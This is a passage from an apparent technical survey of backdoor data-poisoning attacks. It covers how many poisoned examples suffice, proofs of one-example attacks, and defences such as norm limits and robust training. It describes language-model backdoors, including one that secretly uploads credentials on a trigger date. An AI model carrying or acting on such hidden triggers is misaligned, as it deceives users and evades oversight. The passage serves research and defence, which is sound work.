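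The share of poisoned examples did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when they did. With too little clean data showing when not to upload, the model often learned to upload regardless of the date.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports a possible exception to the finding that a small number of poisoned examples is enough. The poison was in the pretraining text of a 4-billion-parameter model, which then went through several stages of further training, ending with reinforcement learning. At poison shares of 0.01% and 0.0005%, the finished model responded to the trigger on at most 1.4% of prompts. If these shares refer to tokens, the smaller one is about 500,000 of the 100 billion in the training text, slightly more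 than the 420,000 in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. But the backdoor had to survive the later training, and the behaviour was more complicated than in that experiment. Each run also used only one seed, and the training text was the same size in every run, so the count and the share fell together. The result shows that a few hundred thousand poisoned tokens are not always enough, but it does not show whether the attack failed because of the count or the share.

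### Where theory and experiment part ways

In the experiments, as in the theory, adding clean data hardly protects against a fixed amount of poison. But the experimental results don't match the theory on the effect of a larger class. For standard families of neural networks, the VC dimension grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. Using the number of weights in place of the VC dimension in the bound, with $\varepsilon=0.05$, gives 12 billion poisoned examples for a network with 600 million weights and 260 billion for one with 13 billion. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents for both. In the experiment on added weights, the larger model needed fewer examples than the smaller one.

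The bound gives a number of poisoned examples that is enough for an attack, but fewer may also work, so this result does not refute it. The bound also comes from a kind of argument that, as Manoj and Blum acknowledge, does not explain how neural networks generalize. Still, the result means that the bound cannot predict how many poisoned examples an attack on a language model needs. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution of the poison by extra clean data.

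The number of poisoned examples needed differs widely between behaviours, from about 50 for a model that starts to comply with harmful requests to about 1,000 for one that secretly uploads credentials. These experiments also used different models, triggers and training settings, so the gap may not be due to the complexity of the behaviour. Souly and colleagues leave that question open. A set of experiments that varied only the behaviour would help answer it more than another comparison across papers.

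### When one example is enough

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor. Their attacker knows no individual training example, whereas earlier proofs of this kind assumed an attacker who knows the whole training set or the exact distribution behind it. To attack a linear classifier, the attacker needs only the learning algorithm and its settings, the number $n$ of training examples, a limit $R$ on the length of clean inputs, and a limit $B$ on the size of the classifier's scores.

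The attacker picks a random direction and places one example there, at distance $r$ from the origin, with the target label $+1$. In Manoj and Blum's setting, by contrast, the attacker must apply the trigger to randomly drawn clean inputs. The learner chooses the weights $f$ that minimize

$$\tfrac12\|f\|^2+C\sum_{(x,y)}\max\big(0,\,1-y\langle f,x\rangle\big).$$

The first term penalizes large weights. The second penalizes every example whose score does not reach 1 on the correct side, and $C$ sets the balance between the two.

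At the minimum, $f$ is a weighted sum of the training examples, and every example that falls short of a score of 1 enters with the full weight $C$. Suppose the poisoned example $x_p$ falls short. Its own contribution to its score is then $Cr^2$. Each clean example can lower that score by at most $C\tau Rr$, where $\tau$ limits the cosine of the angle between a clean input and the poison. The score is therefore at least

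$$Cr^2-Cn\tau Rr .$$

For large enough $r$ this exceeds 1, which contradicts the assumption that the poison falls short. Solving for $r$ gives the condition in the theorem:

$$r>\tfrac12\Big(n\tau R+\sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2+4/C}\Big).$$

At test time, the trigger adds $B$ copies of $x_p$ to an input. The clean part of the score is at least $-B$ and the added part is at least $B$, so the total is never negative, and every triggered input gets the label $+1$. The proof requires a learner that gives $x_p$ a score of at least 1. ERM guarantees only a positive score, which might be too small for $B$ copies to outweigh the clean part.

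The attacker makes up for using only one example by making it very large. Suppose there are 1,000 clean inputs with 784 features each, as in small images of digits, and $R=C=1$. With probability 99%, a random direction has a cosine below about 0.18 with every clean input. The condition then requires the poisoned example to have a length of about 176, while no clean input is longer than 1. The required length grows with the number of clean examples, so more clean data makes this attack harder. If the attacker knows a direction orthogonal to every clean input, $\tau$ is zero and a length just above 1 is enough, however many clean examples there are.

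Among neural networks, the theorem covers those that have no bias terms and use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, so a large enough multiple of the poison outweighs any clean input. The theorem also assumes an idealized kind of training, in which the layers are very wide and the weights move only a limited distance from their random starting values. The attacker must also know how quickly the network's output can change near the poisoned example.

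Peinemann and colleagues also bound the damage to clean performance when the clean data do use the poison's direction. They prove that the poisoned model's average loss on clean inputs is at most $1/(1-1/n)$ times its average loss on a mixture in which a share $1/n$ is poison. With 1,000 training examples, the factor is 1.001. The bound limits the damage only if the learner does well on the mixture. The result also assumes that every training example is drawn at random from the mixture, so about 37% of training sets contain no poison.

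More direct evidence comes from their experiments on seven data sets, including spam detection from word counts, images of digits, and photographs of vehicles and animals. In classification, one poisoned example made the linear models and the ReLU networks assign the target label to every triggered test input. Performance on clean data fell modestly in some cases and not noticeably in others. For models that predict a number, the attacker has to query the poisoned model to hit the chosen value exactly, and the attack did worse without queries.

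The poison in practice was also much shorter than the theorem requires. On three data sets, including the spam data and the photographs, it was no longer than the longest clean input. The trigger also stayed within that length on the spam data, but on the photographs it was about four times as long as the longest clean input. Peinemann and colleagues do not study whether a defender could detect the attack. An example 176 times as long as any other would be easy to find, and inputs with a fixed range, such as pixel values, may not allow one that long.

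### Bounds that weaken as the share shrinks

Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, analyse an attacker who poisons each training example with probability $\rho$, by shifting the input by a fixed trigger and changing its label to the target. They bound the poisoned model's average loss on triggered inputs by

$$\frac{r}{\rho}+C\Big(\frac{h}{\rho}\Big)^{\alpha}.$$

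Here $r$ is the model's average loss on the poisoned mixture, and $C$ and $\alpha$ depend on the loss function. The quantity $h$ is the chance that a clean input lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, measured along the trigger's direction. This chance is small when the trigger moves inputs far outside the clean data.

Both terms grow as $\rho$ shrinks. Suppose the average loss on the mixture is 0.001 and $h$ is zero. With 5% poison, the loss on triggered inputs is at most 0.02. With 0.1% poison, the bound is 1, which is the largest possible loss when the model predicts a probability and is scored by absolute error. A model could then fail on every triggered input and still have an average loss of 0.001. Manoj and Blum avoid this problem by requiring the learner to fit every poisoned example.

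Attacks with small poisoned shares may still succeed even though the bound for them is weak. Wang and colleagues prove that attacks succeed for fixed shares, where the loss on the mixture falls towards zero as the training set grows. They count an attack as successful if the poisoned model's loss on clean and triggered inputs shrinks at least as fast as a clean model's loss on clean inputs, up to a constant factor. Peinemann and colleagues point out that this factor could be large enough to leave the loss on triggered inputs high for any realistic training set.

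Wang and colleagues leave open when an attack can succeed with a poisoned share that falls to zero, and conjecture that the answer depends on the clean data and the learner. They give $k$-nearest neighbours as an example of a learner for which the share might matter. It labels an input by a majority vote among the $k$ closest training examples. If all the clean examples near a triggered input have its true label, the attacker needs more than $k/2$ poisoned examples to win the vote. People often set $k$ to the square root of the number of training examples, in which case the attacker needs more than 500 poisoned examples for a training set of a million and more than 5,000 for one of 100 million. The number needed grows with the clean set, even though the share falls from 0.05% to 0.005%.

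## What training does with spare capacity

Memorization capacity depends on which classifiers a hypothesis class contains, not on which of them a training program returns. ERM allows weights of any size, but most real programs penalize large weights, stop early, or start from small random weights and change them only as much as the data require. A class can therefore have the capacity for a backdoor that training never produces, or produces only when the trigger is strong enough.

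### A limit on the size of the weights

Manoj and Blum describe a learner that detects poison that ERM would fit. It uses linear classifiers with two added requirements. Every training example must score at least 1 on the correct side of the boundary, and the norm (length) of the weight vector must stay below a fixed limit. Neither requirement has an effect without the other. Halving all the weights halves the norm without changing any predicted label, so a norm limit alone excludes no classifier.

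Suppose the best linear classifier separates the clean classes with a distance of $\gamma$ on each side of the boundary. To give every clean input a score of at least 1, its weight vector needs a norm of $1/\gamma$, and the learner limits the norm to exactly this value. Manoj and Blum prove that if the trigger is no longer than $\gamma$ and there are enough clean and poisoned examples, no weight vector within the limit gives every training example the required score. Such a vector always exists for clean data, so if there is none, the training set must be poisoned.

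The proof assumes that some weight vector $w$ within the limit does fit everything, with $+1$ as the target label. By uniform convergence, $w$ then gives the required scores to nearly all new clean inputs and nearly all new triggered ones. At least one input from the other class must therefore score $-1$ or less without the trigger and $1$ or more with it. A trigger of length $\eta$ changes a score by at most $\|w\|\eta$, so

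$$\|w\|\;\geq\;\frac{2}{\eta}.$$

Since $\|w\|$ is at most $1/\gamma$, the trigger would have to be at least $2\gamma$ long, which contradicts the assumption. The number of examples the proof requires grows with $R^2/\gamma^2$, where $R$ is the length of the longest clean input. This number does not depend on the number of features.

An example in the plane shows how the limit works. The clean points are $(1,0)$ with label $+1$ and $(-1,0)$ with label $-1$. The trigger adds $\eta$ to the second feature, so every poisoned example is the point $(-1,\eta)$ with the label $+1$. For weights $(a,b)$, the clean points require $a\geq1$ and the poison requires $-a+b\eta\geq1$. The shortest weight vector that satisfies both has $a=1$ and $b=2/\eta$. If the limit on the norm is $B$, the poison fits only if

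$$\eta\;\geq\;\frac{2}{\sqrt{B^2-1}} .$$

At $B=1$ the learner cannot fit a trigger of any length, because fitting the clean points uses the whole norm. At $B=1.25$ the trigger must be at least 2.67 long, and at $B=\sqrt5$ a length of 1 is enough. The memorization capacity is positive in all three cases and for every $\eta$ above zero, and the norm limit $B$ only determines how much of it the learner can use.

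With a finite training set, even the strictest limit on the norm leaves some slack, because the gap between the classes in the sample is usually a little wider than the true gap. If it is 10% wider, fitting the clean data takes a norm of only $0.91/\gamma$. The remaining slack can accommodate a trigger perpendicular to the clean data if the trigger's length is at least about $4.8\gamma$.

The learner can run this test without knowing the trigger. It solves the standard support vector machine problem, finding the smallest norm that gives every example a score of 1, and compares the result with $1/\gamma$. But it has to know $\gamma$ in advance, and a single honest labelling mistake can make the data impossible to fit. Tuning the limit on held-out clean data does not help. In the plane example, a learner with any limit of 1 or more can classify clean data perfectly, so validation does not favor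 the strict limit.

Exposing the poison also does not necessarily disable the backdoor. Suppose $B=1.25$, $\eta=2$, and the learner minimizes the average amount by which scores fall short of 1. As long as fewer than about a fifth of the examples are poisoned, it chooses the weights $(1,\,0.75)$. The poisoned examples then score $-1+1.5=0.5$. Because this is below 1, the training loss is positive, which is a sign that something is wrong. But because the score is above zero, every triggered input still gets the target label. An owner who counts only wrong labels in the training data would find none and miss the backdoor.

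### Trigger strength against poison share

In the plane example, the condition for a perfect fit is the same for one poisoned example as for a thousand. But a learner that minimizes average error may fit a few examples poorly, so for this learner the share of poisoned examples matters. Seddik and Seddik worked out exactly how a smaller share raises the trigger strength an attacker needs.

Their clean data form two Gaussian clouds, one for each class. The attacker takes a share $\pi$ of one class, moves those inputs a distance $\alpha$ in a fixed direction, and gives them the other label. The model is a single artificial neuron,

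$$f(x)=\langle w,x\rangle+\frac{\beta}{2}\langle u,x\rangle^2+c ,$$

trained by least squares on unlimited data. Its first term is an ordinary linear classifier. Its second term measures how far an input lies along the direction $u$, on either side, and $\beta$ sets how much this counts.

With fixed features, $u$ is a random direction that training cannot change. In a space of many dimensions, such a direction is almost perpendicular to the trigger, so the squared term barely responds to it and the model behaves like a linear classifier. For learned features, Seddik and Seddik assumed that $u$ points in the direction that responds most strongly to the trigger, which keeps the mathematics exact. When they instead trained $u$ with the rest of the model on data that was 10% poisoned, its response to the trigger reached between 64% and 95% of the maximum.

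The linear model learns a weight along the trigger's direction that is proportional to $\pi\alpha$, the product of the poisoned share and the trigger's length. A triggered input lies a distance $\alpha$ along that direction, so the weight changes its score by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. To keep this change constant as the poisoned share falls, the attacker must increase $\alpha$ in proportion to $\pi^{-1/2}$.

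With learned features, the squared term is about $\alpha^2$ on triggered inputs. Least squares gives it a coefficient $\beta$ proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$, so the term changes the score in proportion to $\pi\alpha^4$. As $\pi$ shrinks, the attacker needs $\alpha$ to grow only as $\pi^{-1/4}$. If $\pi$ is 100 times smaller, the trigger must be 10 times stronger with fixed features and about 3.2 times stronger with learned ones.

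Seddik and Seddik's formulas give the following trigger strengths for a 90% attack success rate on two clouds that a clean model separates with 93% accuracy. Strength is measured in standard deviations of the clean data in the trigger's direction.

| Poison share of the attacked class | Fixed features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 18.8 |

An auditor who assumed fixed features would overestimate the required trigger size by a factor of 4 in the first row and 13 in the second. The owner would notice little in either case, because the loss of clean accuracy shrinks with the square of the poison share. Learning features lets the attacker approach the highest reachable success rate with a smaller trigger, but it does not raise that rate, which for these clouds is about 98.5% when the poison share is small.

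The features need not match the trigger closely. Seddik and Seddik estimate that the less demanding law applies once $u$ responds to the trigger at about $\pi^{1/4}$ of the greatest possible strength. This threshold is 32% at a poison share of 1% and 10% at a share of 0.01%, so weaker features are enough when poison is rarer.

The formulas also imply that a trigger needs less strength in directions where the clean data vary little. When the trigger lies along one of the data's principal directions, the required strength in Seddik and Seddik's formula is proportional to the data's standard deviation in that direction. Their discussion states the opposite, but the formula agrees with the earlier results on the best trigger direction.

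Their tests based on image data support the two laws, with reservations. They took pairs of classes from three standard collections (the digits 3 and 8, pullovers and coats, ships and birds), measured the mean and spread of each pair, and drew 10,000 training points from matching Gaussian clouds. The required trigger strength followed the predicted exponents closely. But the points were artificial, and the poison shares ran from 1% to 36%, far above those in the language-model experiments. In a separate comparison, a neural network that learned its features needed a weaker trigger at every poison share than the same network with frozen features.

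The most striking figures are harder to interpret. On the digits, with a 1% poisoned share and a trigger of strength 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with learned features and 15% with fixed ones. Clean accuracy also differed, at 97% with learned features and 85% with fixed ones, although the theory predicts almost the same accuracy for both. The model with learned features may therefore have differed in more than its response to the trigger.

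Seddik and Seddik offer their result as a mechanism for the near-constant poison counts found in language models, but it explains them only in part. If the number of poisoned examples stays constant, their share falls as the clean set grows, so under both laws the attack still needs a stronger trigger. In the pretraining experiments, the share fell 22-fold while the trigger phrase stayed the same. The trigger would have had to be 2.2 times as strong under the law for learned features, and 4.7 times as strong under the law for fixed features. Larger models might respond more strongly to the same phrase, which would make up the difference, but neither study measured this.

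A better explanation may be that the Gaussian clouds spread in every direction, leaving no dimension unused. If the spread along the trigger shrinks to zero, so does the required strength, whatever the poison share. This is the spare-capacity case, where the number of poisoned examples matters rather than their share. A phrase that never occurs in ordinary text is probably closer to an unused dimension than to a noisy one.

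### When a stronger training trigger weakens the attack

Seddik and Seddik assume that the attacker's trigger is equally strong during and after training. In practice the strengths can differ. For example, a sticker on a real stop sign has to stay small, but the attacker may put a much larger one in the training images. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, from May 2026, finds that making the training trigger stronger eventually hurts the attacker.

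In the plane example, a learner that fits the data with the smallest possible norm gives the second feature a weight of $2/\alpha$ when the training trigger has strength $\alpha$, because a stronger trigger needs less weight to move the poisoned points across the boundary. Suppose the attacker then uses a trigger of strength 0.5. If the training trigger had strength 0.8, the weight is 2.5 and a triggered input scores $-1+1.25=0.25$, so the attack works. If it had strength 2, the weight is only 1 and the score is $-0.5$, so the attack fails.

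The general theory covers linear models trained with a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ on two Gaussian clouds, where the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples. The trigger's direction is assumed to be nearly unrelated to the difference between the classes. For squared error, the learned weight along the trigger has the form

$$\frac{c_1\alpha}{c_2+c_3\alpha^2}$$

with positive constants. For a weak trigger it grows in proportion to $\alpha$, because the poison pulls harder. For a strong one it falls like $1/\alpha$, because a small weight already gives the poison its target score and a larger weight would overshoot.

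Regularization, which here means the penalty on large weights, changes where the peak lies and how high it is. With far more examples than features and a small poison share $\varphi$, the most damaging training strength is about

$$\alpha^*\approx\sqrt{\frac{s^2+\lambda}{\varphi}},$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the clean data along the trigger. A larger penalty forces the attacker to train with a stronger trigger and leaves less weight on it even then.

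The table gives the attack success rates that the theory predicts in one case with unlimited data. Each class mean is a distance 1 from the origin, and the variance is 1 along the line between the means and 0.01 along the trigger. The attacker poisons 5% of the training set and later uses a trigger of strength 0.5.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Training strength 0.5 | Training strength 1.5 | Training strength 5 |
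|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 48% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 33% | 24% |
| 1 | 17% | 20% | 22% |

A clean model gets 16% of the same inputs wrong, so the attack in the last row has almost no effect. Clean accuracy stays between 83% and 84% in all nine cases. The penalty barely affects it because clean data vary little along the trigger, so a weight in that direction contributes almost nothing to the clean task. The first row also shows that a stronger trigger can make the attack less effective even without a penalty.

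The law for fixed features still holds when the attacker can choose the best training strength. The highest weight the attacker can get along the trigger is proportional to $\sqrt\varphi$, so a share 100 times smaller requires a trigger 10 times stronger when it is used.

For logistic regression and similar methods, the proof uses the penalty to bound the weights. If all weights are zero, the average logistic loss is $\ln 2$ and the penalty is zero. The trained weights must have a total loss plus penalty no higher than this, so their penalty cannot exceed $\ln 2$, which gives $\|w\|\leq\sqrt{2\ln2/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the norm is at most about 3.7, a limit much like the explicit one in Manoj and Blum. Once a strong trigger has moved the poisoned examples far onto the target side, they add almost nothing to the loss, so putting more weight on the trigger would reduce it very little.

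The same pattern appeared outside the theory's assumptions. The tests used a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, and photographs from two classes, with 5% poison. The trigger was a two-by-two-pixel patch in a corner. Averaged over 25 runs, the attack was most successful when the trigger used in training had intermediate strength. Accuracy on clean images rose with the strength of the trigger. Poison with a faint trigger is hardly different from ordinary images with wrong labels, which make the network less accurate, while a strong trigger lets the network separate the poison from the rest.

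### Experiments on model complexity

Earlier experiments had linked simpler models to weaker backdoors. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) varied the strength of regularization and, for classifiers that compare inputs by distance, how sharply the output could change between neighbouring inputs. Its method gives the poisoned examples almost no weight in the training loss at first, then raises that weight and tracks how quickly the model learns the backdoor. More complex models learned it faster. In some settings, the attack failed while clean accuracy stayed high, as in the table rows with a penalty.

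The experiments also distinguished two kinds of complexity. Weakly regularized classifiers had to increase their weights to learn the backdoor, while more flexible ones learned it with little change. Limiting the weights would therefore restrain the weakly regularized classifiers more. *Backdoor Learning Curves* notes that earlier work on defences had not made clear why reducing complexity helps. The 2026 theory gives a reason for linear models, which is that the penalty removes weight from directions the clean task hardly uses.

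In *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li and Liu (2024) studied mislabelled poison in a two-layer network that learns its own image filters. Their experiments on two real data sets agreed with the theory. Like Seddik and Seddik's neuron, the network is very small by today's standards.

In *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) described a text backdoor as a memorized link between the target label and one repeated element, such as a word, a sentence structure or a style. Language models can also memorize whole training examples, such as a passage with someone's address, but a backdoor requires only the link. They proved an upper bound on the backdoor's error that falls as the element appears in a larger share of the training examples, and their experiments showed the same trend.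 They also pointed out that attacks with a different trigger for every input have low success rates unless the attacker controls training, because in ordinary training the model has no common element to memorize.

This use of spare capacity is narrower than the formal definition allows. A hypothesis class may contain classifiers that give any chosen label to a set of inputs with nothing obvious in common, but training may never find them. The dense secret rule, which fine-tuning could not teach, is an extreme case.

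The size of a model seems to matter less. The number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor a language model stays nearly constant as models grow, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each added parameter gives the attacker more capacity to exploit. But the larger models also trained on more text, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of size.

### Parameter count, norm or learned features

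Of the three, parameter count is the worst predictor of vulnerability. In the plane example, adding a thousand features that are zero on both clean and triggered inputs would not change any threshold. In Seddik and Seddik's formulas, the number of features enters only through quantities such as class separation and the trigger's strength relative to the noise. The peak in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* appears whether there are fewer features than examples or more. Extra input features help the attacker when the trigger can spread over them. For example, changing 100 pixels by 0.1 each gives a trigger of length 1, ten times the length of a trigger that changes one pixel by 0.1.

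The norm is a much better predictor for linear models, but only when compared with the norm the clean task needs. In the plane example, a norm of 1.25 leaves 0.75 for the trigger's direction after the clean task is fitted, and multiplying that 0.75 by the trigger's length shows whether the poison fits.

The norm of a deep network is harder to interpret. In a network with ReLU activations and no bias terms, multiplying the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 changes the total norm but leaves every output, and so the backdoor, unchanged. Limiting only the last layer's norm has a similar weakness, because that layer is a linear classifier on features that the earlier layers compute. If those layers learn to stretch the trigger's direction tenfold, the shortest trigger that fits at a limit of 1.25 drops from 2.67 to 0.27.

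For networks, the best predictor is therefore how strongly the learned features respond to the trigger compared with how much they vary on clean data. The comparison between frozen and learned features supports this most directly, because it changes how a network trains without making it larger. The evidence is still thin, because none of these studies measured size, norm and response to the trigger on the same set of large networks. In practice, an owner can measure the response only after finding the trigger or guessing what it might be.

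## Testing a training set by robust training

Clean training data contain no triggered inputs to contradict the poison, but a learner who knows which triggers the attacker might use can add such inputs. In the spam example, the learner can add the hidden mark to clean spam emails, keep the label "spam", and check whether a filter still catches them. Manoj and Blum prove that, under certain assumptions, a learner who does this for every possible trigger gets either a classifier that none of the triggers can fool or proof that the training set contains poison.

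### Robust loss

The ordinary error rate tests a classifier on each example as it stands. The *robust loss* tests it on every version of the example that the trigger family can produce, and counts an error if the classifier gets any version wrong. For a classifier $h$ and a training set $S$, it is

$$L(h,S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\;\max_{\mathrm{patch}}\;\mathbf{1}\big[h(\mathrm{patch}(x))\neq y\big].$$

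The family always includes the patch that changes nothing, so the robust loss is never lower than the ordinary error rate. *Adversarial training*, or robust training, means looking for a classifier with low robust loss. For a neural network, the training program searches for the most harmful change to each example, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the changed example correctly.

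Suppose a training set has 1,000 clean emails, half of them spam, and 20 poisoned emails, which are spam carrying the attacker's mark and labelled "not spam". A backdoored filter that catches unmarked spam but lets all marked mail through makes no errors on this set, while the true classifier makes 20, so ERM picks a backdoored filter. Robust loss also tests the 500 clean spam emails with the mark added. The backdoored filter gets all 500 wrong, while the true classifier still makes only 20 errors, so minimizing robust loss favours the true classifier. Each extra clean spam email adds one more error for the backdoored filter.

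### Accept or reject

Manoj and Blum's procedure has two steps. The learner finds the classifier in the hypothesis class with the lowest robust loss on the training set. If that loss is at most $2\varepsilon$, the learner keeps the classifier, and otherwise rejects the training set as corrupted. The theorem requires a number of clean examples of order

$$\frac{V+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

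where $V$ is the VC dimension of the *robust loss class*. This class contains one function for each classifier, which records the examples on which that classifier makes a robust error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the procedure then defeats the attacker.

Suppose first that the lowest robust loss is above $2\varepsilon$. The true classifier makes no robust errors on clean examples, because no trigger in the family changes their true label. It gets every poisoned example wrong, because those labels are false. Its robust loss therefore equals the poisoned fraction of the training set, and the lowest robust loss is at most this fraction. So more than a $2\varepsilon$ fraction of the training set is poisoned, and the learner is right to reject it.

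Now suppose that the learned classifier $\hat h$ has a robust loss of at most $2\varepsilon$, and that the poison share $\alpha$ is at most one half. The clean examples contribute only part of the total loss, so

$$(1-\alpha)\,L(\hat h,S_{\mathrm{clean}})\;\leq\;2\varepsilon .$$

The robust loss on the clean part is then at most $4\varepsilon$. By uniform convergence, the robust loss on new data is at most $5\varepsilon$. This bounds the success of every trigger in the family, including those the attacker did not use. The bound holds however the attacker chose the poisoned examples, as long as the clean ones are a random sample.

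For linear classifiers with 100 features, $\varepsilon=\delta=0.01$ and all constants set to 1, the theorem requires about 1.1 million clean examples. An accepted classifier then has a robust loss of at most 5% on new data. If half of all mail is spam, no trigger gets more than 10% of spam through, but if only 2% is spam, a trigger could get all of it through without exceeding the bound.

The published proof treats a heavily poisoned set differently. It assumes that the learned classifier fits every poisoned example, although a classifier with a robust loss of $2\varepsilon$ may miss some. A direct count avoids this assumption. Suppose a classifier fits a share $q$ of a large random batch of poison. It then gives the target label to about the same share of new triggered inputs, so it makes robust errors on at least that share of clean examples from the other class. If these make up a share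 $p$ of the clean data, its robust loss is at least about

$$\alpha(1-q)+(1-\alpha)\,p\,q ,$$

which is never below the smaller of $\alpha$ and $(1-\alpha)p$. With balanced classes and less than a third poison, the smaller of the two is $\alpha$. The lowest robust loss is then roughly the poison share itself, so the test also estimates how much poison there is.

### Choosing the trigger family

The learner does not know the true classifier but must know which triggers leave that classifier's labels unchanged. Knowing these triggers can reveal the classifier itself. If the family of triggers consists of every shift perpendicular to a linear classifier's weight vector, the learner can work out the weights, up to scale and sign, with almost no training data. Manoj and Blum have a less extreme case in mind, in which a wide gap separates the classes and the family contains only shifts too short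 to cross it.

The plane example with clean points $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ shows that a learner who chooses the wrong family can reject clean data. If the family allows shifts of up to 1.2 in any direction, both points can be shifted to the origin. Any label a classifier gives the origin is wrong for one of them, so the robust loss is at least 1/2 and the learner rejects the data.

If the family allows shifts of up to 0.5 but the attacker's trigger adds 10 to the second feature, the learner accepts a backdoored classifier. The weights $(1,\,0.3)$ give the poisoned point $(-1,10)$ a score of 2, and a shift of 0.5 changes any score by at most about 0.52. The classifier therefore has zero robust loss on the clean and poisoned points, even though the trigger works every time.

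If the family of triggers is infinite, the true classifier can have a robust loss of 1 even when each trigger keeps the true label with probability 1, because every clean input might have its own trigger that changes its label.

A defender rarely knows the family as well as the theorem requires. In *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (2025), retraining a sensor-data classifier on samples from the attacker's trigger generator raised its accuracy on triggered inputs to 94%. The paper concludes that the defence works if the defender has that generator. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) looks for learning methods that work for any family without a description of it, but these methods still need some other access to it.

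### When low robust loss does not carry over to new data

The guarantee for an accepted classifier depends on the VC dimension of the robust loss class. In *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) proved that an attacker who can shift inputs by a limited distance does not change this dimension for linear classifiers. It is $d+1$ in both cases, for $d$ features and a constant term.

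Other classes can behave very differently. Cullina and colleagues give an example on a grid of points with whole-number coordinates, where each classifier labels a single grid point $+1$ and all others $-1$. The VC dimension is 1, because no classifier labels two points $+1$. Suppose the attacker can change each coordinate by at most 1, and the two points $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ both have the true label $-1$. A classifier makes a robust error on either point if the attacker can move that point to the grid point the classifier labels $+1$.

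| Special grid point | Robust error on $(-1,1)$ | Robust error on $(1,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | yes | yes |
| $(0,1)$ | yes | no |
| $(1,0)$ | no | yes |
| $(1,1)$ | no | no |

All four patterns occur, so the robust loss class has a dimension of at least 2. The same construction with $d$ coordinates gives a dimension of at least $d$, while the ordinary VC dimension stays at 1.

In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) extended this kind of construction to a class of VC dimension 1 that cannot be robustly learned by any *proper* learner, meaning one that must return a classifier from the class. The class contains a perfectly robust classifier, but no amount of clean data guarantees that a proper learner finds a good one. They also proved that a learner that may return a classifier from outside the class can succeed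 whenever the ordinary VC dimension is finite. That result assumes an untampered training set, so it does not replace Manoj and Blum's test.

Each classifier has a set of inputs whose label can flip under an allowed change. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that some proper learner succeeds if these sets also form a class of finite VC dimension.

Only the decision to accept depends on this dimension. A minimum above $2\varepsilon$ proves poisoning even when the dimension is infinite, because the proof for this case does not use uniform convergence.

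### Computing the minimum, and what follows a rejection

Manoj and Blum acknowledge that minimizing robust loss may be intractable, but they note that efficient methods exist for linear classifiers with limited shifts. These methods can quickly check whether any classifier has zero robust loss. Such a classifier always exists for clean data, so if there is none, the data must contain poison. But a learner who wants to tolerate a little poison has to minimize the number of robust errors when no classifier fits perfectly, and that problem is NP-hard in general.

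For neural networks, the search for harmful changes and the training are both approximate. If the search misses the worst change, the measured loss is too low, and the learner may accept a vulnerable network. The loss is too high when training stops short of the best network, which may lead the learner to reject clean data.

Rejecting the training set stops the backdoor but leaves the owner without a classifier, so an attacker who cannot plant a backdoor can still attack availability. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a million clean emails, about 20,400 poisoned ones bring the poison share to 2%, above which the learner may reject the set. Manoj and Blum suggest inspecting the rejected data by hand or using a program to remove the poison.

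### A trial on handwritten digits

Manoj and Blum tried the test on MNIST, a standard set of about 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The trigger was a faint "X" in the top left corner, and the target label was 0. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and neither the attacker nor the search for harmful changes could alter any pixel by more than 0.3. They trained a small network with two convolutional layers for only two passes over the data.

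The theorem suggests a prediction for the robust loss. Without poison, the network's robust loss was 0.09. If it does equally well on the clean images when poison is added, and gets all the poisoned images wrong, its total robust loss should be $\alpha+(1-\alpha)\cdot0.09$. The table compares this prediction with the results of robust training.

| Poison share | Predicted robust loss | Measured robust loss | Ordinary training error | Backdoor success |
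|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0% |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0% |
| 15% | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 1% |
| 20% | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0% |
| 30% | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 5% |

Manoj and Blum estimated the robust loss from 5,000 random training images, which gives a sampling error of about 0.02. The prediction is within this error of the estimate for poison shares up to 20%. At 30%, the network also did worse on clean images, with a robust loss of 0.19 on the test set. With 0.19 in place of 0.09, the formula gives 0.43, close to the measured 0.41.

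With ordinary training, the backdoor worked 100% of the time at every poison share of 5% or more. The results for the other nine target labels were similar, and the backdoor's highest success rate after robust training was 6%. Robust training reduced accuracy only slightly. Error on clean test images rose from 2% without poison to 3% with up to 20% poison, and to 6% with 30%.

A small amount of poison would be difficult to detect from the robust loss alone. At a poison share of 5%, the loss was only 0.04 above its clean value, which an owner without a clean data set would not know. The robustly trained network's ordinary training error is a clearer sign. It was 0.02 without poison, and with poison it stayed within about 0.02 of the sum of that baseline and the poison share. It is also easy to calculate on the whole training set, because it requires no search for harmful changes. If an owner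 missed the poison at 5%, the trigger would still have failed on the robustly trained network, as the theorem predicts.

The robust loss of an ordinarily trained network can't be used to test for poisoning. It was 1.00 at every poison share, including zero, because small changes could fool the network on almost every image.

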